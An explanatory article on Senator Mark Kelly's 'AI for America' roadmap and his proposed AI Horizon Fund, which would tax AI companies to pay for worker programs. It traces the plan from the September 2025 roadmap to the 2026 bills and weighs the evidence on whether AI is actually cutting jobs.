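# Mark Kelly's "AI for America" roadmap and its plan to make AI companies pay for protecting workers

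## What the roadmap is and what happened in March 2026

AI for America is a policy paper by Mark Kelly, a Democratic US senator from Arizona, about the economic effects of artificial intelligence and who should pay to deal with them. It proposes the AI Horizon Fund, a federal fund that would take money from the largest AI companies and spend it on workers, infrastructure and safety. Kelly released the paper, which he calls a roadmap, on 17 September 2025. In March 2026, a financial news site reported it as if it were new. On 24 September 2026, Kelly introduced a Senate bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, to carry out the roadmap's proposals for workers.

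Kelly was a Navy pilot and then an astronaut before he entered politics. He flew 39 combat missions in the 1991 Gulf War and four space shuttle missions, including Endeavour's last flight, which he commanded. He joined the Senate at the end of 2020 and sits on its Armed Services and Intelligence committees. In 2022 he helped negotiate the CHIPS Act, a law meant to boost US semiconductor manufacturing. When the roadmap launched, Axios described him in *Mark Kelly* as a potential 2028 presidential candidate who was trying to become a major Democratic voice on AI.

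Senator Mark Kelly's roadmap, *AI for America*, is about twenty pages long and opens with the fund. Kelly does not settle where its money would come from, but lists as options to discuss charges on heavy use of power, water and land, on profits from AI-driven advertising tools, and on AI windfalls. A chapter on workers follows, with proposals for union apprenticeships, community college courses, AI literacy training, better labor statistics and more generous unemployment insurance. The infrastructure chapter is mostly about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, and how to keep the cost of powering them off household electricity bills. In the last substantive chapter, on public trust, Kelly calls for rigorous testing of AI models before release and raises questions about children, crime, elections and the battlefield, most of which he does not try to answer.

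A roadmap of this kind has no legal force. Congress does not vote on it, and it can leave details unsettled, whereas a tax bill has to specify who owes the tax, on what and at what rate. Kelly did commit to two features of the fund. He wants it to be a trust fund, a federal account whose income the law reserves for stated purposes, and he wants its money to go out as mandatory spending, under a standing law that needs no yearly funding vote by Congress. Social Security works the same way, with payroll taxes flowing into its trust funds and benefits going out every month without a new vote. This arrangement would let a training program plan beyond a single budget year, but the amount of money would depend on what the taxes bring in, and a later Congress could rewrite the law.

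### The post, the headline and the date

On 9 March 2026, three days after a letter on AI and job cuts, Kelly wrote on X that big companies "are signaling they'll use AI to shrink their workforce". He added that too many Americans were already feeling the impact and that his roadmap, which he did not call new, had solutions.

The news site Benzinga published Gairola (2026), *Mark Kelly Warns Big Companies Will Use AI To Slash Jobs*, before dawn the next day. Gairola wrote in the headline that Kelly "unveils" the plan and repeated the claim in the opening sentence. The article consists of the post, a sentence on the plan's general aims, and remarks about AI and jobs from the economist Mark Zandi, Bill Gates and Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. It does not mention the fund. According to a note at the end, AI tools helped produce the text.

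The roadmap was by then almost six months old. Kelly had presented it on 17 September 2025 at an Axios summit in Washington, where he said he had consulted the industry beforehand and hoped for Republican support. Two days later he took it to a panel at Arizona State University. Others who covered him in the same week of March had the date right. Brookings, the Washington research institution, dated the roadmap to "last fall" on its event page, and Broadband Breakfast's *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (2026) dated it to the previous September.

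The slip matters a little because a reader who took "unveils" literally would think Kelly wrote the plan in response to what companies were signaling that winter. He had written it earlier, based on forecasts, and in March he offered it as the answer to a newer worry.

### What Kelly argued at Brookings

Kelly gave the fullest account of his thinking on Wednesday 11 March, in a public conversation at Brookings. According to the transcript, Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026), the roadmap grew out of frustration after a Senate session where Sam Altman of OpenAI, Gates, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and others, perhaps twenty people in all, each spoke for about five minutes. "Nothing happened," Kelly said. When he asked his staff whether legislation was coming, not much seemed to be moving, so his office talked to utilities, AI companies and universities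 and wrote its own paper.

Kelly repeatedly compared AI to social media. He said Congress had done nothing about social media for two decades, and by then nobody much liked the result. He said he asks parents of young children whether they would rather their kids smoked or used social media as teenagers, and about half choose cigarettes. His anecdote is not survey data, but it conveys the regret he wants Congress to avoid. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who had worked at Google and Twitter, had made a similar point at the Arizona State panel. In ASU News' *Sen. Kelly, ASU President Crow discuss AI industry workforce training* (2025), Goldman describes a "fever" at the start of a technology boom, when people in Silicon Valley treat social problems as bugs they can fix later.

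The comparison with social media is a good argument for acting early, but a weaker one for this particular plan. Parents mainly blame social media for harming their children, which is relevant to the roadmap's pages about safety. The fund is mostly about jobs and power lines, and Congress's record on social media is less relevant to those.

Kelly acknowledged that he doesn't know how AI will affect jobs, and said anyone who claims to know is "probably lying". He pointed out that past gains in productivity had gone along with economic growth and more jobs, which gives some reason to doubt that AI will replace workers en masse. He therefore argues for protecting workers as a form of insurance, because the losses may never come, but if they do, it will be too late to start building training programs. However, a tax on AI companies has a cost whether or not the losses come, so even someone who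 accepts the uncertainty has to ask how large the fund should be and when it should start paying out.

Kelly did give the audience one number, but he misstated it. He said there are estimates that the country could have 12 million unemployed people by 2030 or a couple of years later. The figure matches one in the roadmap, but there it refers to 12 million job *transitions* by 2030, and Kelly credits it to a July 2023 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm. A transition here is a move from a field where demand for labor is shrinking to one where it is growing. Some people who make such a move spend months without pay, and others go straight to a new employer. Displacement is narrower and means losing a job because a technology now does the work. Unemployment, by contrast, counts the people who are out of work and looking for it at a given moment. Twelve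 million transitions spread over several years could therefore leave far fewer than 12 million people unemployed at any one time.

At Brookings, Kelly proposed funding worker training and electricity infrastructure. He argued that unions already train workers well but need money to train more, and that jobs are available because chip makers such as TSMC and Intel are building factories in Arizona and struggling to find staff. He said each of the two utilities serving greater Phoenix has about eight gigawatts of power available and requests from companies for another eight within five years. Utilities normally spread the cost of new plants and lines over all their customers, but Kelly wants the fund to pay for some of that construction. He said that older people in Phoenix die every summer because they cannot afford to run their air conditioning, and higher rates would put more of them at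 risk.

Audience members pressed Kelly on who would pay. A questioner from the think tank Singularity University objected that AI only automates tasks and that employers decide to cut jobs. He or she asked whether the plan could change the behavior of companies that use AI, or that use it as an excuse for cuts. Kelly replied that some chief executives want to grow with the staff they have while others want to shed costs, and asked why both kinds shouldn't contribute. He named no mechanism that would discourage layoffs. Josh Rudolph of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, then asked whether the charge should fall only on developers of the most advanced models or also on the platforms that deploy them, whether start-ups should be exempt, and what to do about foreign firms. Kelly called these good questions and said his office was still talking to AI companies. Six months after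 the launch, he had not publicly settled whom the fund would charge.

Kelly said members of Congress often introduce a "messaging bill" to make a point, with no expectation that it will become law. He said of his own effort, "That is not this." He acknowledged significant obstacles in Congress and joked that under the Senate's rules a NASA rocket would never leave the launchpad, but he counted on support from both parties. MeriTalk's *Kelly Urges Congress to Act on AI Regulation* noted that he gave no date for legislation.

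In April Kelly made a shorter version of the case to the CBS journalist Bob Costa at Semafor World Economy, a conference run by the news company Semafor. His office published excerpts as *At Semafor World Economic Summit, Kelly Talks About Centering Workers on AI* (2026), in which he describes people driving to work and wondering whether AI will replace them that day. He again proposed a fund supported by AI companies, data center companies and others that benefit from AI, arguing that taxpayers should not carry the cost alone. But he set a higher goal than he had in March, saying that government's job was to put guardrails in place so that "millions of people do not lose their jobs". The roadmap is not really designed to do that, since it contains a good deal about preparing people for new work and supporting those who lose their jobs, but no limit on layoffs.

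### From the roadmap to the bill

The main dates are these:

- 17 September 2025: Kelly releases the roadmap and says legislation will follow "eventually".
- 11 March 2026: he says at Brookings that the paper "will now turn into legislation".
- 10 June 2026: with two Indiana Republicans, Jim Banks and Todd Young, he introduces the AI DATA Act, numbered S.4742.
- 22 September 2026: he announces the Make AI Work for Americans Act in a speech on the Senate floor.
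- 24 September 2026: he introduces it.

The June bill is the part of this agenda for which Kelly has found Republican partners, and it imposes no tax. According to the tracking site PolicyRisk, it would have the Census Bureau and the Department of Labor run new recurring surveys on how AI affects jobs and work. In his announcement, *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*, Kelly presented the bill as building on the roadmap, which included better labor data among its recommendations. People can support collecting that data even if they disagree about whether AI is destroying jobs.

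Kelly's tone toward the companies had changed by his September speech. In the roadmap he had called on them to be "good partners" and argued that money spent on workers and the power grid would protect their own success. *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* (O'Sullivan, 2026), a report for the Phoenix radio station KTAR, quotes him as saying on the Senate floor that the country could not expect corporations to help "out of the goodness of their hearts". He also gave a different reason for charging them, which was that they were getting rich from a technology trained on humanity's research, knowledge and work. The bill, he said, would make them give some of that wealth back. On this argument, the companies would owe the money even if AI eliminated no jobs. The longer extracts in Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech, Arizona Senator Mark Kelly Calls for a* (2026) also include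 a comparison to the space shuttle, where he said you don't form a committee when the master alarm is flashing.

Two days later, Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced the bill, which kept the idea of a dedicated federal trust fund. The revenue options of 2025 had become three taxes, on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits. The tax on AI use depends on measuring what AI systems generate, usually in tokens, which are small pieces of text or other data, often shorter than a word, that AI models read and write. Developers already count tokens because they commonly charge for their models by the token.

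Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), published the day after the introduction, reported no cosponsors and gave neither a bill number nor a committee. A tax bill without cosponsors looks much like the messaging bills Kelly disowned in March. In his favor, he had by then specified the taxes, a $30 billion start-up appropriation and a level of unemployment benefits.

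Under the Constitution, bills that raise revenue must originate in the House of Representatives, so a senator's tax bill cannot become law on its own, though Congress can put its contents into a bill that began in the House. Within the Senate, tax bills normally go to the Finance Committee, and many go no further. One example is a bill Kelly cosponsored. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *American Innovation and Jobs Act* (2025), lists more than a dozen cosponsors from both parties, and the bill's last recorded action is its referral to Finance on 7 May 2025, the day it was introduced.

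If a committee sends a tax bill on, it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and reach a vote. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures, requires only a simple majority. The House and Senate must then agree on one text, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Kelly will have to introduce the bill again unless it passes within weeks.

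## Whether companies are cutting jobs because of AI

Kelly wrote on X on 9 March 2026 that big companies were signaling AI job cuts and that too many Americans already felt the effects. The first claim was correct, as a few large employers had signaled such cuts that winter, and others have since. The second is harder to support. Economists working with payroll records have found no general loss of jobs to AI. They have found that young people in certain occupations are having trouble getting hired, but they disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

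### The forecast of 12 million job transitions

Senator Mark Kelly's figure of 12 million transitions comes from *Generative AI and the Future of Work in America*, a McKinsey report by Kweilin Ellingrud and colleagues. The report counts only changes of occupation, so it would include a cashier who retrains as a nursing assistant but not one who loses a job, even to a self-checkout machine, and finds the same job at another shop. AI is only one of the causes in the forecast, which also accounts for other kinds of automation, online shopping, an aging population that needs more health care, and investment in infrastructure and clean energy. The total therefore doesn't show how many of the 12 million moves AI would cause. Spread over seven years, they come to about 1.7 million a year, or roughly one percent of the American workforce.

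The forecast could also be too low. It came out eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, before AI systems could do much work without a person guiding each step.

Twelve days after releasing the roadmap, Kelly told an audience that without guardrails and training programs "we could see millions of people laid off" by the end of the decade (Chalfant, 2025, *AI could spur millions of layoffs, Kelly warns*). He may be right, but a count of transitions is poor evidence for that prediction.

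### What the companies said

Kelly's post named no company, but it was most likely prompted by Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, which had announced layoffs eleven days earlier, on 26 February. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey cut 4,000 jobs, reducing the staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that AI tools combined with smaller teams had created a way of working that "fundamentally changes what it means to build and run a company". He thought most companies were late to this conclusion and predicted that the majority would make similar cuts within a year. According to FOX 13 News' *Block layoffs* (2026), he also told his staff that the company was not in trouble and that its gross profit was still growing. Kelly was warning about this kind of layoff, in which a profitable company cuts jobs and gives AI as the reason.

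Other employers were vaguer. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January, three months after cutting 14,000. JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data as Washington Scrambles* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned employees that generative AI and software agents would probably shrink parts of the corporate workforce over time. That prediction about later cuts doesn't explain these 16,000. Pinterest cut just under 15 percent of its staff and cited a reallocation toward AI, according to the business site Funder Intel (2026). Such a reallocation is displacement only if AI now does the work of the people dismissed, and a company may instead want their salaries to pay for AI projects. A second report in Fortune (2026) placed UPS, Dow and the Washington Post in the same run of layoffs, but described layoffs across the country as still at fairly healthy levels.

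Within days, people were questioning Block's explanation. Bloomberg's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described a suspicion that companies were presenting ordinary cost-cutting as technological progress. The staffing firm Kelly Services credits the term "AI-washing" to the research company Forrester and notes that executives might be tempted to do it because investors would rather hear about AI than about a struggling business. Block's share price rose 22 percent on news of the cuts. In April, Jason Droege, the head of the AI company Scale AI, said many firms were only using AI as an excuse for layoffs. The economist Claudia Sahm accepted that Dorsey had made a choice about AI but doubted that others would follow. In *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026), she argued that Block does not represent the tens of millions of US businesses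 and that it had other options.

Employers also have reasons to understate AI's role in job cuts. Blaming AI signals to the remaining staff that they may be next, and it draws attention from senators. At the conference where Droege spoke, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said chief executives were publicly playing down the cuts they were considering, as Semafor's *CEOs, lawmakers, tech leaders diverge on AI workforce impacts* (2026) reported. A company can also shrink without announcing layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has roughly halved its headcount this way since 2022, and its chief executive credits AI.

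Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused its layoffs, because nobody can observe whether the jobs would still exist without AI. Suppose a software company's programmers can write code twice as fast with AI, its sales are flat, and it lays off a fifth of them. It might have kept them all if sales had been growing, to build more software, or if it had not had AI, because it would have needed them. The manager recording the reason for the layoffs could truthfully write either "AI" or "weak demand".

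### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tallies the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give, and has counted AI as a separate reason since 2023. Employers blamed AI for 54,694 cuts from January through November 2025, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025). They blamed it for 142,393 over the same months of 2026, according to the firm's latest count, reported in the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

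| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| March 2026 | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Employers blamed AI for 160 percent more cuts than a year earlier, but total cuts fell by 41 percent. AI's share quadrupled partly because cuts for all other reasons fell by about half. Much of that fall occurred because 2026 had no equivalent to the mass layoffs of federal workers in early 2025. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts government cuts at 23,794 through November, down 92 percent. Hiring plans rose by 36 percent over the year, and the unemployment rate in October was 4.1 percent.

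AI was the leading reason employers gave for job cuts in March, the month of Kelly's post, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, so he was right about the direction. But the monthly figures fluctuate because a few large companies can dominate them. In November the consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their most since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. This one multiyear plan therefore probably accounts for a good part of November's AI total. CME Group (2026) warns that the count doesn't separate layoffs planned for the near term from later ones.

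Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that in November consumer products makers and insurers had begun citing AI too, and were tying it to long-term plans for how they work, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008. AI-washing may have spread from technology companies to these quite different industries, but the wider range of companies citing AI makes it somewhat more likely that AI is really causing some of the job cuts.

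Even at face value, 142,393 announced cuts in eleven months is few for the United States, where employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out any jobs AI has removed through slower hiring, and it includes cuts that may never happen.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records, which don't depend on anyone's explanation for job cuts. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", a rating of how much of the work a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do or speed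 up. Software development and customer service rate high, and construction rates low. They compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Across all ages, the researchers saw no widespread displacement. Employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the group most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the three least exposed. For every 100 young workers in the most exposed occupations in 2022, there were now 89. There would have been 110 if their employment had grown as it did in the least exposed occupations. The study's headline figure is 19 percent, the amount by which 89 falls short of 110. About half of that gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so the figure does not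 mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. Growth in other occupations made up for most of the decline, and employment of the whole age group fell by only 1.9 percent. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. A slump that hit a whole occupation, such as the end of the pandemic boom in technology, should have hurt 45-year-olds as well. The gap among younger workers also remains when the economists leave out computer occupations or technology firms.

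Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, which strictly speaking is not displacement. This fits Kelly's picture of companies using AI to shrink, but the people affected are mostly graduates who never got the job, and more generous unemployment insurance does little for someone with no job to lose. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hyman and colleagues (2026), who report suggestive evidence that AI-exposed college graduates in California faced higher layoff rates.

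How people use AI at work also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes an index that classifies conversations with its AI model, Claude, as automating a task or helping a person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched the index to occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation. The effect shrank with age. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people used Claude more as a helper. This is the study's most direct evidence of how AI might affect employment, because a general downturn in office work would probably not match the difference between automating and helping so closely. However, the index covers only one company's product, and people who use Claude may not be typical of their occupations.

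The economists think this is because AI is good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, picked up through practice, which is harder for AI to replace. When the economists tested this across occupations, the pattern for codified knowledge was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for how many workers had degrees, but the pattern for tacit knowledge among experienced workers remained.

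### Why the evidence conflicts

Some studies seem to contradict this one because they cover a larger group of workers. The Budget Lab at Yale found in 2025 that AI exposure was not yet affecting whether people had work. In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but did see signs that hiring of young people in exposed occupations had slowed. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate coalition calls for data about AI impact on labor market* describes both studies. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large change for them can barely show in an average. Unemployment is also a poor measure of missed hiring, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take one in a restaurant or go back to school.

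The disagreement over how much AI has contributed to the gap among young workers is more serious, and much of it concerns education. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely held by graduates, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent of workers with degrees. This makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from a bad market for young graduates in general. Using firms with records going back to 2018, the economists estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate halved to 9 points and was only marginally significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, it dropped to about 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

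The better estimate depends on why graduates are struggling. If AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of the effect that the economists are trying to measure, so the larger estimate is better. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which is evidence against education being the full explanation.

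The timing also makes AI's role harder to judge, because exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and had begun losing ground before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young workers' relative position in these occupations rose 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen 30, leaving it 17 points below where it started. If this were only a return to normal, the decline should have stopped around the end of 2022, but it continued for more than three years.

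Interest rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. Controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changed the estimate. Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that it accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and employment, perhaps because employers are reluctant to train beginners remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to ADP data and still found a role for AI. Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job postings, so the difference in data may explain why the two teams disagree.

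The ADP sample may exaggerate the problem because it contains too many large firms and manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. For 2022 to 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's (2026) own summary of the research, places most of the discrepancy in education, health care and public administration, and attributes part of it to recent revisions to the survey's population weights. A sixfold difference is still large, and the survey data stop in 2024, before much of the widening. Tucker (2026) found patterns by age and industry in US Census Bureau administrative data that broadly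 agree with the ADP results, which makes it less likely that those results are a quirk of one company's clients.

The Stanford team has also changed its headline measure. In 2025 it led with a 13 percent decline, estimated by comparing workers within the same firm to filter out the ups and downs of particular employers. The revised paper leads with the simple comparison that gives 19 percent. The within-firm estimates still show a decline, but they now depend more on how the economists set up the analysis. The team acknowledges this and calls its findings descriptive, meaning that it hasn't shown AI to be the cause.

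Several researchers have tried to find out whether AI is causing job cuts by comparing companies that adopt it with companies that don't. But companies that adopt AI early tend to differ from the rest in other ways, and some may stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do later.

On present evidence, AI is probably reducing the hiring of young people in some occupations, by an amount nobody has established, but it has not caused mass unemployment. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) records a similar view from Peter Orszag, the head of the investment bank Lazard. The day after Kelly's post, his bet was that AI had not affected the overall labor market much so far but would do so increasingly over the next five years.

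### What workers fear

Fear of losing work to technology has grown faster than the measured losses. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27 percent of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The polling company Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone between 3 and 24 August, but only 507 of them were employed (Gallup, 2026), so a seven-point rise is near the limit of what the poll can detect. The rise since 2017 is more reliable because it is larger. The share that year was 13 percent, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the poll by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The same report gives 34 percent for people under 45 and 19 percent for those older, which matches the age pattern in the payroll data.

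In separate surveys between 2023 and early 2026, Gallup asked workers how likely it was that new technology, automation or AI would eliminate their job within five years. In most rounds, only 3 or 4 percent said "very likely". The question covered technology in general, not just AI, and workers can worry about losing a job without expecting to lose it. The results help explain why a senator would take up the issue, but they aren't evidence that anyone has lost a job.

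### The letter asking for better data

Three days before his post, Kelly joined four other Democrats and four Republicans in urging the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to collect more data on AI and jobs. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) was dated 5 March and released the next day. Warner and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley led the group. Kelly's office described him as a leader too and presented the letter as part of the roadmap. The senators wrote that federal data on AI lagged well behind what private organizations had. They had some backing from Congress as a whole, because a statement accompanying that year's spending law had encouraged the bureau to study job loss, creation and displacement from AI.

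They proposed changes to three surveys:

- The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, would get occasional supplements about AI and questions about the tasks people do at work.
- The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which goes to employers, would ask for the occupations and wages of people they hire and people who leave. It would also ask how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to the employer's use of AI.
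- The National Longitudinal Survey, which follows a group of young Americans through life, would start a new group and ask its members about AI.

The household survey could link changes in people's tasks to their hours, pay and employment, and it would include people looking for a first job. Economists had asked for a similar supplement the previous September, with questions on entry-level work and training, in *Letter Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025), published by the advocacy group ARI. But workers often don't know why an employer let them go or never called back. The sample is also small once it is divided by age and occupation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the existing data too noisy at that level to support many conclusions.

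The question about occupations in the employer survey may be the most useful of the proposals. The survey gives the number of hires but not their jobs, so economists can't tell from it whether employers have stopped hiring junior programmers while still hiring nurses. Adding occupations would let economists check part of the ADP finding against a national sample. To test it fully, they would also need workers' ages, which the senators did not ask for. The question about AI layoffs would have the same weakness as the Challenger count, because it relies on the employer's own explanation. It would still be an improvement, since the bureau keeps individual answers confidential and employers couldn't use them to impress investors.

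The longitudinal survey would take years to produce useful results. It could then show whether people who missed out on a first job because of AI caught up later, which none of the current studies can do.

A Labor Department spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had received the letter and was reviewing it. Some of the letter's requests are in the AI DATA Act, which Kelly introduced in June with Banks and Young, who had also signed the letter. Kelly (2026) says in a one-page summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026*, that the bill would write the employer survey and the longitudinal surveys into law, along with a survey of how Americans spend their time. The Census Bureau would have to ask businesses about AI adoption and its effects on their workforce every quarter for ten years, and the Labor and Commerce departments would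 publish a yearly report. The summary does not mention a supplement to the household survey.

Warner and Hawley had already proposed going further with the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced in November 2025. It would make companies and federal agencies report to the Labor Department every quarter on jobs cut because of AI. The bill was before the Senate's labor committee when FedScoop wrote about the letter. Mandatory reports would include cuts that companies never announce, but each company would still decide for itself which of its cuts were due to AI.

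## The AI Horizon Fund: how money would come in, be governed and be spent

A company would owe money to the AI Horizon Fund whether or not it had cut any jobs. The bill's three taxes fall on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits, so the government could collect them without working out which layoffs AI had caused, the problem that makes layoff counts unreliable. But this also ties payment less closely to harm, since a profitable company that hired thousands of people could owe more than a struggling one that replaced half its staff with AI.

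### From tax to program

If the fund works like other federal trust funds, large technology companies would pay the advertising tax to the Internal Revenue Service. The Treasury would add the money to the government's general cash and credit the same amount to the fund's account. Until a program needed the money, the account would hold Treasury bonds, which here are promises by one part of the government to pay another. In the meantime, the Treasury could spend the cash on anything, such as soldiers' pay or interest on the national debt.

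The fund would mainly pay for grants for paid service jobs that lead to careers, programs for entrepreneurs and small businesses, and higher unemployment benefits, according to Roll Call. The service-job grants would go to whoever runs the programs, while the money for benefits would probably pass through the state offices that already handle unemployment claims. The fund would also use some of its income to repay the Treasury for its start-up money.

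A federal trust fund is less binding than a private trust because Congress can rewrite its terms, while a private trustee has to follow the terms the founder set.

### Why Kelly wants mandatory spending

Senator Mark Kelly's roadmap proposes mandatory spending, so the fund would not have to wait for yearly appropriations bills, which Congress often passes late. The main benefit, though, would be to prevent the tax that companies pay from sitting unspent, as happened with the Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund. Since the 1980s, importers and other port users have paid a tax into that fund, largely to dredge shipping channels. Congress had to approve the spending each year and often approved less than the tax raised, partly because an unspent balance makes the federal deficit look smaller. By 2020 the fund had about $9 billion on its books while ports waited for dredging. Without mandatory spending,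 appropriators could do the same to a fund for displaced workers, especially in a year when few people were losing jobs to AI.

In exchange, Congress would give up a yearly chance to ask whether the programs work. If a training program left people no better off, it would keep getting money until Congress passed a new law. That is a real drawback when the programs are untried at this scale and nobody knows how large the threat is.

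Mandatory spending also protects a program less than Kelly implies. It shields the program from the yearly budget fight, but the law behind it can still set a ceiling or an end date. Kelly wants to avoid repeating Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, which he says too often failed them and lacked money. But that program's spending already counted as mandatory. Congress had capped its training funds, and in July 2022 it let the authority to admit new groups of workers expire.

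It is unclear whether the bill keeps this part of the roadmap. Kelly's office announced a trust fund, but as the harbor fund shows, a trust fund's spending is not always mandatory, and Roll Call does not report whether it would be here. Spending on unemployment benefits, at least, would probably be mandatory, because Congress cannot easily guarantee a legal minimum if it has to approve the money every year.

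### What changed between the roadmap and the bill

| | Roadmap (September 2025) | Bill (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Options for discussion, including charges on power, water and land use | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits |
| Start-up money | Partly from outdated federal programs | $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid |
| Workers | Apprenticeships, courses, AI training, more generous unemployment insurance | Training, paid service jobs, small-business support, unemployment benefits of at least 75 percent of wages |
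| Power and water | Included | Not among the uses Roll Call lists |
| AI safety testing and research | Included | Not among the uses Roll Call lists |
| Guidance | Educators, workers, unions, experts and industry | A council of AI experts, including from labor, higher education and workforce development |

The paid service jobs are the most important addition. The roadmap had nothing like them, and its proposals for new workers relied on apprenticeships and courses. Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that such jobs could give entry-level workers squeezed out by AI some experience and judgment, in Kelly's collection of endorsements, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The jobs would also reach the graduates whom unemployment insurance misses. The help for small businesses has grown too, since the roadmap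 only mentioned in passing that some displaced workers might start a company.

Infrastructure is the largest omission. Kelly used it as his example of why the fund was necessary in an interview at the roadmap's launch, which his office excerpted in *ICYMI*. A year later, O'Sullivan still wrote that companies would pay toward power and water needs as well as training. But her report appeared the day before Kelly introduced the bill, and further down she lists only training, paid service and support for people who lose their jobs. Roll Call, which quotes the bill's text, treats energy as part of Kelly's broader plan. Kelly's floor speech supports that reading, since he named only the same three uses in it.

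The charge on power, water and land disappeared along with the spending on power and water. Dropping both is consistent, because the charge would have made the companies that strain the grid pay to strengthen it. Dropping the spending also keeps the fund from spreading its money too thin. Kelly wrote in the roadmap that data centers would require more than 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity within five years. Even at $1 billion a gigawatt, which would be cheap for a new power plant, that comes to more than $50 billion, not counting transmission lines. Paying a meaningful share of that could easily have used up the start-up money. But the narrower fund would do little for a worker with a secure job and a rising electricity bill.

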